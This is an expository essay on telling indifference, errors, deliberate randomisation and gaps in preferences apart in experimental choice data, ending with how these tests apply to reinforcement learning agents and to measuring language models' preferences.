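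A small improvement to one option distinguishes indifference from a gap in preferences, as it did for the collector with the egg and the album. It also helps distinguish the other explanations. If the restaurant takes ten cents off the fish, a diner whose tastes change or who makes errors will order it a little more often. A diner who prefers to randomise will probably keep tossing a coin, perhaps one that favours fish.

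Another test is to charge a small fee for a coin toss. An indifferent diner won't pay, because she likes either dish as much as the toss and can choose one without the fee. A diner with changing tastes won't pay either, because the dish she prefers that day is better than the toss.

A diner who strictly prefers randomising will pay a small enough fee to do it, but someone with a gap might pay too. The collector with separate utility functions for money and sentiment valued a toss between the egg and the album at 0.5 on each function. If a fee reduces this to 0.49, she still doesn't prefer either object to the toss, so she may pay for it. Paying for one toss therefore rules out indifference, but doesn't show whether someone has a gap or strictly prefers randomising.

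We can also repeat the question immediately and tell the agent we are doing so. Tastes are unlikely to change within seconds, and someone who has just worked out an answer can give it again.

| Explanation | Small bonus on A | Same question in a row | Coin with a small fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Always A | May vary | Never |
| Changing tastes | A slightly more often | Same answer | Never |
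| Errors | A slightly more often | Same answer, if the agent reuses it | Only by mistake |
| Strict preference for randomising | Usually still mixes | Varies | Yes |
| Preferential gap | May still pick either | May vary | Possibly |

### Repeating a question three times

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reports two of these tests on 80 students in Los Angeles. Each question asked the students to choose one of two lotteries, which paid in tokens worth five cents each. In one question, the first lottery gave an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens, and the second gave a 25% chance of 32 tokens, a 50% chance of 45 and a 25% chance of 56. Only one choice from the repeated questions, selected at random, counted for payment, so the students couldn't spread their risk over several payments.

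The students answered ten questions three times each, with other questions in between. On a fourth occasion they could also pay one token for a coin toss. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and they knew the questions were being repeated.

Ninety per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 per cent still did when the repetitions were in a row. They took a median of seven seconds to answer a difficult question the first time and two seconds for each repetition, so they probably weren't reconsidering it. Twenty-nine per cent paid for the coin at least once.

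Of the students who varied their answers in a row, 79 per cent said afterwards that they did so deliberately, and only one mentioned indifference. One student wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". This sounds like a reason to spread risk over several payments, which the experiment didn't allow. So some students may have applied a sensible habit where it couldn't help them.

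Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation was deliberate. They acknowledge that random utility could also explain it if tastes changed from one screen to the next. The result doesn't seem to depend on small stakes, since half of a separate group of 26 students changed their answers even when the tokens were worth ten times as much.

The same researchers later ran something close to the bonus test. In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), people compared a fixed option with a series of alternatives and could randomise at each step. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that when the fixed option in this experiment was a gamble with an even chance of $20 or nothing, people on average wanted to randomise between it and every sure amount from $5.30 to $12. Someone indifferent between the gamble and $8 should take $8.01 rather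 than randomise, so indifference can't explain a range of almost $7. The experiment doesn't show whether these people preferred mixtures or couldn't compare the options.

### The case for errors

Many economists prefer to explain random choice as error. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, describes a common type of model, named after the psychologist Gustav Fechner, in which an agent choosing between two options is less likely to make a mistake when the difference in how good they are is larger. If the options are equally good, the agent chooses each half the time.

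In 1995 John Hey suggested that such noise, added to expected utility, might explain experimental results better than more complicated theories. Ryan cites an experiment by Schmidt and Neugebauer in which 24 people answered the same 28 questions on three consecutive days. Most violations of independence came from people who had answered the relevant questions inconsistently, so some apparent violations may be errors.

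These models predict choices poorly when options are close in value but easy to compare. One of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions offered 17 tokens for certain or an even chance of 17 or 18. The options differ by only half a token on average, so a model based on the difference in value predicts many mistakes. But the gamble is plainly better, and only 6 per cent of the students varied their answers, even when the repetitions were far apart. In another question, the averages differed by 7.25 tokens, yet 39 per cent varied their answers.

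Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, argue that errors can nevertheless explain most of the inconsistency. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that the difficulty of a question predicted inconsistency better than the difference in expected utility between the options did. But their difficult questions all had small differences in utility and their easy ones large differences, so the two effects were hard to separate. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues added 30 pairs of lotteries with intermediate differences and found that people chose less consistently as the difference shrank.

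They also offered people a free way to randomise. If people had answered inconsistently because they were following a plan to randomise, the proportions in their repeated choices should have matched the mixtures they chose when randomising was an explicit option, but the two did not match.

In another of their experiments, 221 participants paid for a coin only 4.5 per cent of the time. Fifty-six of them, or 25 per cent, paid at least once, which is close to Agranov and Ortoleva's 29 per cent. The two teams' findings therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. A minority will pay for a coin, but only rarely, and some of those payments may be mistakes. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, 4 per cent of students paid for a toss even when one lottery was plainly better.

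The reanalysis of the older data concerns repetitions that were far apart, so it doesn't explain why 71 per cent of the students varied their answers to consecutive questions. Errors may explain much of the inconsistency in ordinary experiments, and people may also randomise deliberately when an experimenter draws attention to the repetition.

In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), subjects could either pay a small amount to choose an option themselves or let a computer pick one at random for free. Most showed what the experimenters call conscious stochastic choice. This is evidence that unnoticed errors aren't the only explanation for random behaviour, but someone who was indifferent between the options would also accept the free draw.

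### A model of deliberate randomising

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) models an agent that randomises on purpose. The agent has complete preferences over lotteries and treats every mixture of the options on a menu as available. It picks the mixture it likes best, and the probabilities in that mixture are the choice frequencies we observe. An expected utility agent fits the model too, but it mixes only between options that tie for best.

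Suppose a diner multiplies a lottery's average score for flavour by its average score for health. This is like Garrabrant's geometric score with two equal sub-agents, and it can favour mixtures in the same way:

| Option | Flavour | Health | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Salad | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Soup | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Fair coin toss between curry and salad | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

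If the menu has only curry and soup, her best mixture gives curry a probability of about 15 per cent. If the restaurant adds salad, she drops the soup and tosses a fair coin to choose between curry and salad. Adding salad makes her more likely to order curry because the two dishes complement each other.

Random utility can't produce this pattern. On any day when she prefers curry to both salad and soup, she also prefers it to soup alone, so a longer menu can't make her order curry more often, a principle called regularity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent in their model must violate regularity somewhere, unless it randomises only between options it likes equally. An experimenter can therefore add and remove options to distinguish deliberate randomising from changing tastes, without offering anyone a coin to flip.

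In a related version of the model, a cautious agent has several utility functions. It uses each one to find the sure amount of money that is as good as the lottery, and values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. A certain $1 million has the same value under every function, but a gamble's value may differ between them, so caution lowers only the gamble's value. This caution can produce both the Allais choices and a desire to randomise. In their experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva found a weak correlation of 0.22 between Allais-type choices and giving different answers when the same question was repeated in a row.

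The model describes the diner's choice of a whole lottery, but it doesn't explain why she eats the curry once the toss has come out that way, instead of tossing again as Machina's mother might. Someone whose behaviour fits the model could therefore still face the money pumps for agents that violate independence.

### Bets on the size of two shapes

An experiment can identify gaps in preferences only if it rules out complete preferences that favour mixing. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, did this by asking 218 students to bet on which of two shapes had the larger area. Everyone wanted the prize of 30 Canadian dollars, so any difficulty came from their beliefs rather than conflicting tastes. Students could bet on either shape or set the odds for a random draw between the two bets.

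For each bet, the students also said what chance of winning would make a lottery as good as the bet, and they could give a range. The computer then drew a lottery. If its chance of winning was above the range, the student got the lottery, and if it was below the range, she got the bet. If it was inside the range, a fair toss decided which she got.

An expected utility agent assigns each of the two bets a single probability of winning, and the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent. It chooses randomly between the bets only if both probabilities are 50 per cent.

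Suppose a student gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for each bet. When the lottery has a 55 per cent chance of winning, she has chosen a toss between the left bet and the lottery over the lottery itself, and she has done the same with the right bet. If her preferences are complete, she must like each toss at least as much as the lottery.

Suppose she also satisfies a condition called convexity, which implies that if two options are each at least as good as the lottery, so is any mixture of them. An even mixture of the two tosses gives her the lottery half the time, the left bet a quarter of the time and the right bet a quarter of the time. Exactly one bet wins, so her overall chance is

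½ × 0.55 + ¼ × 1 = 0.525

She would have to like a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize at least as much as a 55 per cent chance, which makes no sense. But if she has a gap between each toss and the lottery, her choices don't imply that the tosses are at least as good as the lottery, and the contradiction disappears.

The students mixed the two bets in 63 per cent of rounds. Halevy and colleagues divide those rounds as follows:

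| Best explanation | Share of rounds with mixing |
|---|---|
| Indifference, with both numbers at 50 per cent | 32% |
| Consistent with complete, convex preferences | 38% |
| Inconsistent with them, which suggests a gap | 30% |

These shares are inexact. Someone with a gap may happen to give answers that fit complete preferences, so Halevy and colleagues treat the 30 per cent as a lower bound. But careless answers can also look like gaps, and the share was 26 per cent among students who passed three checks with obvious answers. The argument also assumes that the students considered each question separately.

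One comparison supports the distinction between gaps and indifference. The students saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas, and they picked the larger shape about equally often, 58 per cent of the time for the squares and 55 per cent for the rectangles. For the squares, they gave 50 per cent for both bets in half of the rounds and a range in 32 per cent. For the rectangles, they gave 50 per cent for both bets in only 18 per cent of rounds and a range in 54 per cent. Comparing rectangles means weighing height against width, and this, rather than a low chance of being right, seems to have left many students unable to rank the bets.

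Maxmin expected utility, under which tossing a coin was attractive in the urn example, fits these results poorly. It predicts that people will give a single number for each bet, and that the numbers may add up to less than 100 per cent. The students gave single numbers that added up to less than 100 per cent, and made choices that fit the theory, in only 0.5 per cent of rounds.

### How many people fit expected utility theory?

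If an experimenter counted every change of answer as indifference, almost everyone would seem to be indifferent about almost everything. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) used a stricter method in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*. They gave 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of lotteries, five times each, and let them put off a choice at a small expected cost. They then looked for a single ranking, with ties allowed, that fitted a person's choices from all the menus.

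About a fifth of the participants behaved as expected utility maximisers in all 75 decisions. About half of these seemed to be indifferent between at least two lotteries, so their changing answers were compatible with all the axioms.

Other participants became more consistent with practice, although they received no feedback. In the last round, 40 per cent made choices that fitted expected utility theory with no ties, nearly twice the share in the first round. This suggests that some early inconsistency came from errors or from people still working out what they wanted. But most people's choices still didn't fit the theory at the end.

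### Learning algorithms that get a reward for randomness

We may know why a learning program randomises, because someone designed it to. For example, the rule that Pitis studied comes from entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which gives a program a bonus for randomness. The method's "temperature" is 1/β.

Suppose actions A and B give rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 0.1. The program chooses A with probability

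e^(1/0.1) / (e^(1/0.1) + e^(0.9/0.1)) = 0.73

Its average reward is 0.973, and the bonus adds 0.058, for a total of 1.031, compared with 1 for always choosing A.

An observer who saw only the program's choices could mistake its randomising for error. If A and B both gave a reward of 1, the program would choose each half the time. If A's reward rose by 0.01, the program would choose A only 52.5 per cent of the time. A person who makes mistakes when two options are close would choose in much the same way.

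The coin test could also mislead us, because the bonus rewards randomness in the program's own choice of action. If the program always chose a third action that used an outside coin to pick A or B, it would earn an average reward of 0.95 and no bonus. A better test is to offer to remove B from the menu. Under its training objective, the program should give up as much as 0.031 in reward to keep B available. Engineers can also switch off the randomness after training by always running the most probable action, and the same program then chooses A every time.

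### What a language model's samples reveal

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and separate software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Suppose a model that must choose between tea and coffee gives "tea" a probability of 60 per cent. If the software's temperature is set to 1, the standard setting, the answer is "tea" 60 per cent of the time. That figure is 69 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 55 per cent at 2, and almost 100 per cent close to 0. The model is the same in each case, so these frequencies don't directly measure how strongly it prefers tea, or whether it has a preference at all.

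The 60 per cent may also reflect other people's preferences. Language models first learn to predict text that people have written. If 60 per cent of writers would choose tea in some context, a good predictor gives "tea" a probability of 60 per cent, even if every writer has a firm preference. Later training can change these probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that they represent the model's own tastes.

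The order of the options can also create a false impression. If a model always picks the first option and the experimenter shuffles the order, the model will pick A half the time. This looks like indifference. If the experimenter then adds a small bonus to A, the model will still pick A half the time, which looks like a gap. Experimenters therefore need to check the choices under each order separately before interpreting either result.

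In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure language models' preferences by having them choose repeatedly between pairs of described outcomes, presented in both orders, and fitting a random utility model to the answers. In larger models, the fitted utilities explained the choices better, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This is evidence that the answers of more capable models, at least among those available at the time, had some of the structure of expected utility.

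But the method assumes that the answers come from a utility function with noise. If a model chooses each of two outcomes half the time, the method gives them equal utility, whether the model is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised the use of forced choices in the same year. When they allowed neutral answers, GPT-4o's apparent preferences between lives in different countries largely gave way to neutrality. A neutral answer could still mean either indifference or a gap, so the experimenter would need to add a small bonus to one side to tell which.

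A model can strictly prefer randomising even when its utilities for lotteries are close to the average utility of their outcomes. Suppose a model's answers give A and B a utility of 0.50 each and a fair coin toss between them 0.52. The error of 0.02 would hardly affect the average error over hundreds of lotteries, but the model ranks the toss above both options. To detect this, an experimenter would have to offer the toss alongside A and B when the two are nearly tied, and check whether the model still chooses the toss when it carries a small fee.
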